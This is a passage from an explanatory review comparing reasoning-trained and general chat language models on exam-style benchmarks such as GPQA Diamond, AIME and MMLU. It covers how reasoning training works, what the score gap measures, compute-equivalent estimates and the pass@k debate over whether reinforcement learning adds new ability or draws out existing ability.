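# Reasoning Models and General Chat Models on Exam-Style Questions: What the Score Gap Shows

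## What reasoning models, chat models and exam-style tests are

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning at length before giving a final answer. A general chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model, follows instructions and holds a conversation but has had no special training in writing out long reasoning. On the same exam questions, the reasoning model usually gets more right. The score gap is the difference between the two models' accuracies, in percentage points. Researchers disagree about what this gap measures.

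### From predicting text to working through problems

Developers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. To write, the network picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

A network with only this training makes a poor assistant because it continues a text whether or not the continuation helps anyone. Developers address this with instruction tuning. They first train the network on prompts paired with good replies (supervised fine-tuning). They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the network produces replies, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards replies that receive higher rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3, with rewards based on human preferences between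 replies, to produce InstructGPT. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its fine-tuning.

A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. At first, researchers elicited it by prompting alone. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt. In one, reprinted in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of them. The example works through the sum, whereas an ordinary prompt would give only the total. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then on record for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Other researchers found that simply adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt also helped.

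The next move was to train the habit in. OpenAI published few details of how it did so, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out a full recipe from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with a set of tests. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earns a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the required layout, and nothing grades the working in between. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

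advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Over thousands of steps, the model comes to produce more of the kinds of working that tend to end in a correct answer.

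For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues skipped instruction tuning and started from the bare text predictor. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although no one had shown the model examples of self-correction at this stage. The responses were awkward to read and mixed Chinese with English. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, the researchers fixed much of this with a few thousand examples of readable working and further rounds of both kinds of training.

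OpenAI's o1 came first. The company's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024), describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought. Its accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent on each question. Users saw only a summary of this chain of thought. "Reasoning" is a technical label here. Raschka points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that it means the model writes an intermediate trace, not that it reasons as people do.

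### One question, answered two ways

A short genetics problem, used as a worked example in the prompts behind Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, shows the difference. One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele, b, so only people with two copies fall ill. The population is assumed to be in Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, which means the frequency of each genotype can be calculated from the frequency of the allele. The question is what share of people carry b but should not develop the cancer, and the options are (A) 1/400, (B) 19/400, (C) 20/400 and (D) 38/400.

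A chat model told to give only the answer writes a letter with no working before it. If the prompt asks for steps, the model writes something close to the solution that Vals AI supplies: the share with two copies is q² = 1/400, so q = 0.05 and p = 0.95, and the share with exactly one copy is 2pq = 0.095, or 38/400, which is answer D.

A reasoning model reaches the same line after more working. It might calculate q, match 0.05 to 20/400 and start to choose C, then reject C because q is the frequency of the allele, not of the people who carry it. It might next multiply p by q to get 19/400, then double the figure because b can come from either parent. It might also check that the three groups add up (361 + 38 + 1 = 400) before it answers D. This sequence is an illustration, but reasoning models do correct themselves in this way. In a sample that Guo and colleagues print from the training of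 R1-Zero, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the beginning.

Reasoning models generate more text per question than chat models. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI counts about 1,700 tokens per question for OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, 5,000 for its reasoning model o1, and more than 20,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking mode on.

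### The tests

The comparisons rest on structured question answering, meaning questions with a fixed key. Five tests recur:

- MMLU covers 57 subjects, from the humanities to the hard sciences. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) describes 15,908 questions that students collected from practice exams and other free sources online. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a grader checks for an exact match with the right option.
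- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with 12,032 questions, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*. Most have ten options and the average is 9.47, which puts guessing at about 11%. A program picks the chosen letter out of the model's text.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options and a guessing score of 25%. Grading is again by letter.
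- MedQA comes from medical licensing exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 questions in English, and the best method they tried got 36.7% of the English test questions right. The version in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, has four options (25% by guessing) and scores the share of correct choices.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students, with 15 problems to a paper. It offers no options. The answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries, and the grader compares the number with the key.

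AIME is therefore already in free-text format, which has no answer options. Researchers can convert many multiple-choice questions to this format by deleting the options.

Exam-style tests differ in how much step-by-step reasoning improves a model's score. Wang and colleagues found that using a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points over answering directly, but brought no such benefit on the original MMLU. They attribute this to MMLU's reliance on knowledge, which a model either has or lacks.

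Scores also depend on how the grading program reads answers. Wang and colleagues' program searches for a phrase such as "answer is (C)", tries a second pattern if the first fails, and otherwise picks an option at random. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many of these tests, gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, so a model that often uses the wrong format can score lower than random guessing would. The tests are also small enough for luck to affect the scores. One question is worth half a percentage point on GPQA Diamond and almost seven on a single AIME paper, so Guo and colleagues ran each AIME question 64 times and averaged the results.

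GPQA Diamond scores often appear alongside two human scores, 65% for experts who have or are studying for doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives these figures for the full set of 448 questions. The 65% cannot be the same experts' score on the Diamond subset, because a question entered that subset only if both of its expert checkers had answered it correctly.

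### The first well-known gap

The comparison that made reasoning models famous was between o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, and GPT-4o. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of 2025, gives the gap as 43 points on AIME 2024 and 22 on GPQA Diamond. Both numbers match the appendix to OpenAI's announcement, but they come from majority voting, in which each model answered every question 64 times and its most common answer counted. The appendix also gives the accuracy of single attempts, which is closer to what a person gets by asking once.

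| Test and scoring | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 43.3 |
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 35.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, majority of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 22.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, single attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 22.7 |
| MMLU, single attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 4.3 |

On AIME, voting accounts for eight of the 43 points. Voting helps only when the right answer is already the model's most common one, which was seldom true for GPT-4o on these problems. On GPQA Diamond, voting helped both models about equally, so the gap stayed about the same.

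The choice of test affects the score gap far more than the choice of scoring does. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, beat its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, by 40.6 points on AIME 2024, 12.4 on GPQA Diamond, 8.1 on MMLU-Pro and 2.3 on MMLU. A claim that reasoning models are better by a certain number of points is therefore of little use unless it names the exam.

These figures are now out of date. In autumn 2026, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the results page of Artificial Analysis, another testing company, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven of the 198 questions wrong. Vals AI stopped running the test on new models because scores had bunched at the top. Scores in its final table, dated September 1, 2026, range from 95.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to between 50% and 54% for two versions of GPT-4o, with o1 at 73.2%. Three days later, Artificial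 Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index as saturated. It had already removed MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 in a January overhaul, VentureBeat reported. Two strong models can hardly differ by much on tests this close to their ceiling, so the large gaps in the literature come mostly from the models of 2024 and 2025.

### Why the two categories have blurred

In early 2025 the distinction was easy to draw. DeepSeek offered separate models, V3 for chat and R1 for reasoning, and users could not turn off R1's working. The distinction became harder to draw with hybrid models, which let the user switch long working on or off within a single model. Raschka explains how the switch works in Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training data includes some examples with working and some without. When a user turns thinking off, the software places an empty working section at the start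 of the reply, and the model continues from there to its answer.

Some later models replaced the on/off switch with a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much working a model does before it answers. Each model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, from mid-2026, has five or six effort levels. OpenAI has not published how these work, but in its open model gpt-oss, a line of text in the instructions before the user's message sets the level. This line works only if the model has been trained to associate it with an amount of working. Raschka writes that one way to do this is to subtract from the reward for every token, and to subtract more when the prompt specifies low effort. Inkling's developers did roughly that, with effort as a number between 0 and 1. DeepSeek V4's developers instead trained separate specialists for three levels of effort, including one with no written working, and then merged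 them into one model.

According to Raschka, most current language models are effectively reasoning models, and leaderboards now reflect this. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a late-2026 test of tax work, lists most entries by both model and setting, such as "Grok 4.7 (xHigh)". Comparisons today are often between two settings of the same model.

Some models sold as chat models also write long working, which further blurs the distinction. Marie (2026), in *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, tested several models with "Instruct" in their names, a label that implies a direct reply. On AIME problems, many of them wrote thousands of tokens of hesitation and partial attempts before answering. One, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first Qwen3 had with thinking off. Marie concludes that accuracy on such tests is misleading unless the tester also reports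 how many tokens the model used.

Vals AI's table shows that the labels "thinking" and "nonthinking" don't always indicate how much text a model generates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1,800 tokens per GPQA Diamond question with thinking off and 13,600 with it on, as the labels would suggest. But the September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 6,400 in its "nonthinking" mode and 6,300 in its "thinking" mode, and scored five points higher in "nonthinking" mode. Treating those two Gemini rows as a chat model and a reasoning model would wrongly suggest that reasoning does harm, since the amount of text barely changed.

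The labels "reasoning model" and "chat model" describe a model's training and settings, not its architecture. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model with 671 billion parameters, and a hybrid model uses the same weights in its reasoning and chat modes.

The gap has three main possible explanations. Training may have enabled the reasoning model to solve problems that the general model cannot. It may instead have helped the model make better use of ability that the general model already has, which would make it a form of elicitation (the use of prompts, settings and training to bring out a model's best performance). Or part of the gap may come from skill at taking tests, such as working backwards from the answer options. Which explanation fits depends on four questions. Do published comparisons isolate reasoning from other differences between models? Does the advantage carry over to new questions,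 where contamination (test questions or answers in the training data) cannot help? Are higher scorers also more dependable, both in calibration (how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right) and in abstention (declining to answer when the model does not know or the question has no answer)? And can an exam score justify relying on a model where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine, law or finance?

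## The case that the gap is a real gain in problem-solving

The most straightforward interpretation of the gap is that reasoning at length lets a model solve problems it cannot solve when it has to answer at once, and that training makes the model good at such reasoning. If so, the advantage should appear on many kinds of test and persist when researchers hold the rest of the model constant.

### What written working adds

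A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If the first token of its reply has to be the answer, it must do all the work on the problem in the calculation for that token. A model that writes steps first does more calculation with each token and can use the results it has already written. In the genetics problem above, a model that has written q = 0.05 no longer has to find q, work out 2pq and match the result to an option all within a single token's calculation.

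Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning, and compared each model's success with the time people need for the same questions. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. That limit has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The evaluation group METR found a doubling time about half as long for software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but Ward and colleagues credit written reasoning with most of the gains since GPT-4.

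Extra computation explains only part of the benefit of reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), by researchers at Google, found that reasoning helped models recall facts even when the questions did not break down into steps. Meaningless filler in place of reasoning also helped, which suggests that extra tokens are useful in themselves, but its benefit levelled off below that of real reasoning. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the related facts that the model writes down as it reasons, which make the right one easier to retrieve.

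Reasoning models also write differently from chat models, even at the same length. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared two pairs of models, each pair built on a shared base: DeepSeek's R1 with V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They collected answers to 8,262 problems from tests that included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, used another model to label the behaviors in each text, and adjusted for length. R1's texts were about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to a different view of the problem. On a chemistry problem about a chain of ring-forming reactions, V3 never corrected itself and settled on a wrong answer, writing "8 is a reasonable estimate". R1's working on the same problem contains objections such as "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene,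 not benzene."

Such habits could accompany good answers without causing them. Kim and colleagues therefore experimented on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. When they strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise, the model's accuracy rose. This is better evidence than the counts, although it comes from a smaller model and not from R1 itself.

### The gain measured in training compute

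A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret, because moving from 50% to 60% may take far less improvement than moving from 85% to 95%. Almost a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI converted the gap into a unit that developers already use, the amount of computation spent on training. Chat models score higher when developers spend more on pre-training, the initial training to predict text. It is therefore possible to estimate how much more pre-training a chat model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch calculates it in four steps:

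1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and collect each one's training compute and its score on a given test.
2. Fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) that predicts score from compute.
3. Find the reasoning model's score on the curve and read off the compute at that point.
4. Divide this figure by the training compute of the chat model.

compute-equivalent gain = compute implied by the reasoning model's score ÷ chat model's training compute

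Suppose, as an invented example, that every tenfold increase in compute on the fitted curve multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7. A chat model scores 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and its reasoning counterpart scores 73%, or odds of 2.7 to 1. The reasoning model has matched a chat model with ten times the compute, a gain of 10x. The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If each tenfold increase only doubled the odds, the same two scores would imply a gain of about 27x.

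The method gives about 9x for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Epoch thinks the reasoning models it examined most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their chat counterparts, so a bigger training run cannot explain a gain of that size. Epoch repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, with other OpenAI models, and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. At least on these tests, Epoch considers that plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

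Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a hybrid model whose thinking can be turned on or off, so researchers can also use it to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking. The difference between 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off shows the effect of training, and the further gain from turning thinking on shows the effect of longer thinking. Epoch found a roughly even split. Because the two factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3x each.

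The training share supports the claim that the gain is real, because it suggests that the model improved even without extended thinking. But with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet still writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so longer answers probably account for some of the share that Epoch assigns to training.

Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it is unsure that it paired the right models. It had to assume that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, based on Anthropic's description of it as an upgraded version. One of its OpenAI comparisons treats GPT-4o as the basis of o3, which may have come from GPT-4.1 instead. Epoch also had too few models to fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and it had no compute estimates for Gemini. Some of the scores may reflect contamination.

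The curve may also be too steep, which would make the estimated gain too small. Newer chat models benefit from better training methods as well as more compute, but the fit does not separate the two, so it may attribute some of the effect of better methods to compute. Very large gains are hypothetical in any case, since there may not be enough text in the world to train the chat model they imply. Epoch still regards the results as fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

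### How widely the gain appears

Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their chat counterparts on every benchmark in its collection. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but they led by more than five points on most of the others.

The exceptions include GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location, and a test of creative writing. Epoch suspects that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer. But on AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a chat model known for its writing and probably trained on more compute.

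The 10% figure may make the gain look more general than it is, an objection Epoch itself raises. Benchmark designers favour tasks with short, checkable answers because these are easy to grade, and the same tasks are easy to train on. Tasks that suit reasoning models therefore make up a larger share of benchmarks than of real-world work.

Trends over time also support this case, but with a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning line starts with a jump and then climbs two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to write working machine-learning code without tools, showed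 no acceleration. The other three lean towards programming and mathematics. Developers also began using more compute for answers and more reinforcement learning during the same few months, so the timing cannot show which change mattered.

Comparing two models released together avoids the problem of timing. On July 25, 2025, Alibaba released a "Thinking" and an "Instruct" version of Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The Thinking version scored 144.8 and the Instruct version 139.0, and their 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. The best non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the difference equals nearly a year of progress at that pace. However, Alibaba tuned the two versions separately, and their training may differ in other ways.

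### A controlled experiment with one teacher

Epoch had to use models that companies had already built, but Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) built their own pairs for *When Does Reasoning Matter?* They started from identical networks and varied only the style of the answers each network learned from.

All the answers came from one teacher model, Alibaba's hybrid Qwen3-235B-A22B. The researchers gave it each prompt twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on, and collected 1.6 million pairs of answers. About 1.3 million pairs covered general knowledge, common sense, code and mathematics, and 300,000 covered mathematics alone. For one problem about the limit of a sequence, the answer with reasoning off ran to 1,417 characters and the answer with reasoning on ran to 11,225. Both reached the same result, and the shorter one also showed its main steps. On mathematics, the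 experiment therefore compares a short worked solution with a long exploratory one.

The students were Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, which Alibaba had trained only to predict text. Each learned to imitate one style of answer or a mixture of the two. The researchers tested them on 12 benchmarks, three in each of four groups: general multiple choice, general open-ended questions, multiple-choice mathematics and open-ended mathematics. Another large model compared each final answer with the answer key, so that small students did not lose marks for poor formatting.

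On both kinds of mathematics and on general open-ended questions, student models with 3 billion parameters trained on reasoning answers matched or came close to students with 14 billion trained on plain answers. On general multiple-choice questions, the benefit of reasoning answers was small or inconsistent. Plain answers remained competitive there for students below 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest student did best with plain answers alone.

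The researchers also varied the proportion of reasoning answers in the training data. Accuracy on general multiple choice stopped rising once a quarter of the answers included reasoning, and on multiple-choice mathematics it levelled off at three quarters. On open-ended mathematics, it kept rising up to 100% for students of every size. Such a steady rise is hard to explain as an accident of one training run. When the training data covered only mathematics, reasoning answers gave only the larger students an advantage on other subjects.

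The two students in each pair have the same starting network, size, prompts, teacher and grader, so none of these can explain the difference in their scores. This avoids the most obvious objections to comparing models such as o1 and GPT-4o, where the reasoning model is also newer and its training data is secret.

Some differences remain. A reasoning answer is much longer, so a student trained on it gets more training per prompt and uses more computation on each test question. The teacher is probably also right more often with reasoning on, which would give its reasoning students more accurate answers to copy.

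The experiment also trained models only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It shows that a model can learn to write out long reasoning from a stronger model's examples, and that its scores rise when it does. Models such as R1 learn largely from rewards for their own attempts, and Boizard and colleagues did not test what such training adds.

The researchers tested whether the students needed all that text. Longer answers were more often wrong, probably because harder questions lead to longer working, but accuracy fell substantially when the researchers stopped the students at a fixed number of tokens. Scores on some mathematics tests improved when they raised the limit from 16,384 tokens to 32,768, twice the length used in training. Similar limits affect tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security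 Institute (AISI), reports that raising the cap on an agent's computation changes how difficult a task it can solve.

### What the gain costs

In the student models of Boizard and colleagues, reasoning increased computation per answer about sevenfold on open-ended questions and 10 to 15 times on general multiple choice, where it helped least. The same computation might have been better used to run a larger model without long working.

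Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2026), in *Scale or Reason?*, a revision of the same study, answer this with 18 benchmarks. They look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no alternative beats on both compute and accuracy. At equal compute, models trained on plain answers were on or near the frontier in most cases. Models trained on reasoning answers reached it only on open-ended tasks, and only when the student models had at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, training with 25% to 50% reasoning data gave most of the extra accuracy for much less compute.

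The gain is still real, but these results mean that for small models, adding parameters often achieves the same accuracy with less compute. In the 2025 version of the study, students trained on plain answers also stopped improving with size sooner than those trained on reasoning, which suggests that reasoning becomes more worthwhile as models grow. However, the largest student had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

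Several studies from 2026 make matched comparisons in bigger models by turning a single model's thinking mode on and off. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) used 100 difficult multiple-choice questions on actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) covers tests of conversational ability, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) has models predict how individual people answered a survey.

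| Test | Models | Change with thinking on | Cost with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial questions (Schmidt) | Six pairs, average | About +3.5 points | About 2.5 times the price |
| Actuarial questions (Schmidt) | Claude Opus 4.6 | From 85% to 98% | About 4.7 times the price |
| Conversation (*UniDial-EvalKit*) | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | Higher on most benchmarks | 3.7 and 5.5 times the output |
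| Survey answers (*Synthetic Personalities*) | Ministral 3, Gemma 4, Qwen 3 | At most 2 points either way | 3, 5 and 21 times the time |

Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for most of the average gain across the six actuarial pairs. The other five gained less than two points on average, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost two. With only 100 questions, differences this small could be chance. The Gemini result also may not reflect a real contrast, because in Vals AI's tests the reasoning setting barely changed how much a preview of that model wrote.

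Schmidt also set 100 calculation questions without answer options. The strongest reasoning models got about 85% of them right, and strong non-reasoning models got about 70%. The models are not matched pairs, but the wider gap fits Boizard and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps most on open-ended questions.

On the survey task, accuracy hardly changed, but the predictions followed differences between people more closely. In the best case, for Qwen 3, the correlation between predicted and actual answers rose from 0.50 to 0.59. Accuracy alone can therefore understate the benefit of the extra reasoning.

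Thinking can also lower a model's score. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters in a text. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored higher with thinking off. For Gemma 4 31B, the setting made practically no difference on four tasks it could already do almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that long working makes the answer format less consistent, which lowers the score when there is little left to gain. Both models did better on most of the conversation benchmarks with thinking on, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model.

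If reasoning step by step helps only when a model has learned how to use it, asking an ordinary chat model to do so should help less. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) offers mixed evidence. Qwen3's accuracy at predicting which research ideas would succeed rose by about 5 points with thinking on, and GPT-5's rose with each increase in its thinking budget, though by less each time. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, a chat model, fell from 30.0% to 27.4% when it was prompted to reason first. On a second set of questions, however, Llama's score rose from 12.8% to 36.3% with reasoning, so the drop may be weak evidence about chat models in general.

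*ReasonLab* (2026) is a broader test of eight prompt wordings on ten multiple-choice datasets. When a model was not already reasoning, prompts that asked it to reason raised accuracy by roughly four points, and elaborate instructions did no better than simple ones. When the model's reasoning mode was on, no wording made a measurable difference. The four-point gain required no change to the models' weights, so some of the benefit of working through a problem was available before any reasoning training.

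## The case that the gap comes from drawing out ability the general model already has

On the elicitation view, much of the gap resembles the four points that chat models can gain when prompted to reason. The general model could solve many of the problems it gets wrong, but it answers too soon or produces a sound solution only once in many attempts. Reasoning training mainly teaches it when to reason at length and which kinds of reasoning to favour. If so, the gap should shrink when the general model is prompted to show its steps, given many attempts at each question, or allowed to write as much as the reasoning model.

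### One attempt and many attempts

The best-known evidence comes from repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1 averaged over all the questions. Researchers don't know a model's true success rate on a problem, so they collect a batch of attempts and calculate how often a random k of them would include at least one right answer. With 4 right answers in 16 attempts, pass@2 is 1 − (12 × 11) ÷ (16 × 15), or 45%.

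A model can lead at pass@1 and trail at larger k. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at one and worse at the other:

| Invented example | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, which have had only pre-training, with versions that had also had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base models were three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and both versions of each got the same prompt, with no worked examples. On mathematics problems, the versions with reinforcement learning scored higher when each model had a single attempt, but the base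 models overtook them on every test when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

The same thing happened with programming and with mathematics problems that include images. Most of the starting models in those cases were already instruction-tuned, so those results are closer to a comparison between chat and reasoning models.

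Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve almost every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could. For two of these problems, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and these were among the kinds of text it was most likely to write. Two problems are thin evidence, but the result fits the other findings. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

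They found an exception in distillation, where a model learns by imitating a stronger model's working. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored well above its base model at every k. The student models in Boizard and colleagues' study also learned by imitation, so the elicitation view may not apply to their gains.

A smaller test had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. Even before that training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught it to lay out its answers properly, although longer training modestly improved its reasoning.

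*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that spends extra computation on choosing what a base model writes and returns one answer, so the user doesn't have to pick the right one from a hundred attempts. With this method and no further training, the base model was compared with a version trained by reinforcement learning. It nearly matched that version on the kind of problem used in the training and sometimes beat it on other kinds. The tests included GPQA.

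### Lucky guesses and faulty working

Pass@k also rewards guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. A chat model with no reasoning training reached a pass@k of 100% in 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among the 30 values would reach 97% in just 100. On a test with four options, such as GPQA Diamond, random guessing reaches 99% in 16 attempts, so a high pass@k there is almost no evidence of ability. Even on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

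Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a set share of its attempts. They did this for five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems:

| Model | Solved in at least 20% of attempts | Solved in at least 80% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no further training | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After standard reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 12.0% |
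| After a version that preserves variety | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Reinforcement learning clearly made the model more reliable, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' claim that training makes right answers more frequent. Part of the dispute is over what it means to say a model "can" solve a problem. One success in a thousand attempts shows that the model is able to produce a solution, but few people would call that skill.

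Yue and colleagues anticipated the guessing objection and read the working behind the base model's rare successes. The model got 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems right at least once, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound working. The same was true of 5 out of 6 problems on AIME 2024. Guessing correctly is also almost impossible on their programming tests, because a solution has to pass a set of checks.

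Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more of the models' reasoning and reached a different conclusion. They counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were right, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning several times. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k. But when the reasoning also had to be right, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more persuasive because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended.

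The advantage was small on two easier tests. There was none on Minerva, perhaps because the training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The result also depends on how well a small model spots errors in long solutions, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its harder decisions by hand.

### Training that extends what a model can solve

A fall in pass@k could also hide new ability. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training often uses eight attempts per problem. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In one run, the last three quarters of training raised pass@1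 on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

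This is good evidence that a falling total can hide gains. It is weaker evidence that the gains reflect wholly new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average still has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. With more attempts, the model would probably have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems.

Standard training also has a blind spot, since the problems that would extend a model's range are the ones where every attempt fails and it learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this in three rounds of training. In each round, they:

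1. gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find the ones at or just beyond its limit;
2. trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these;
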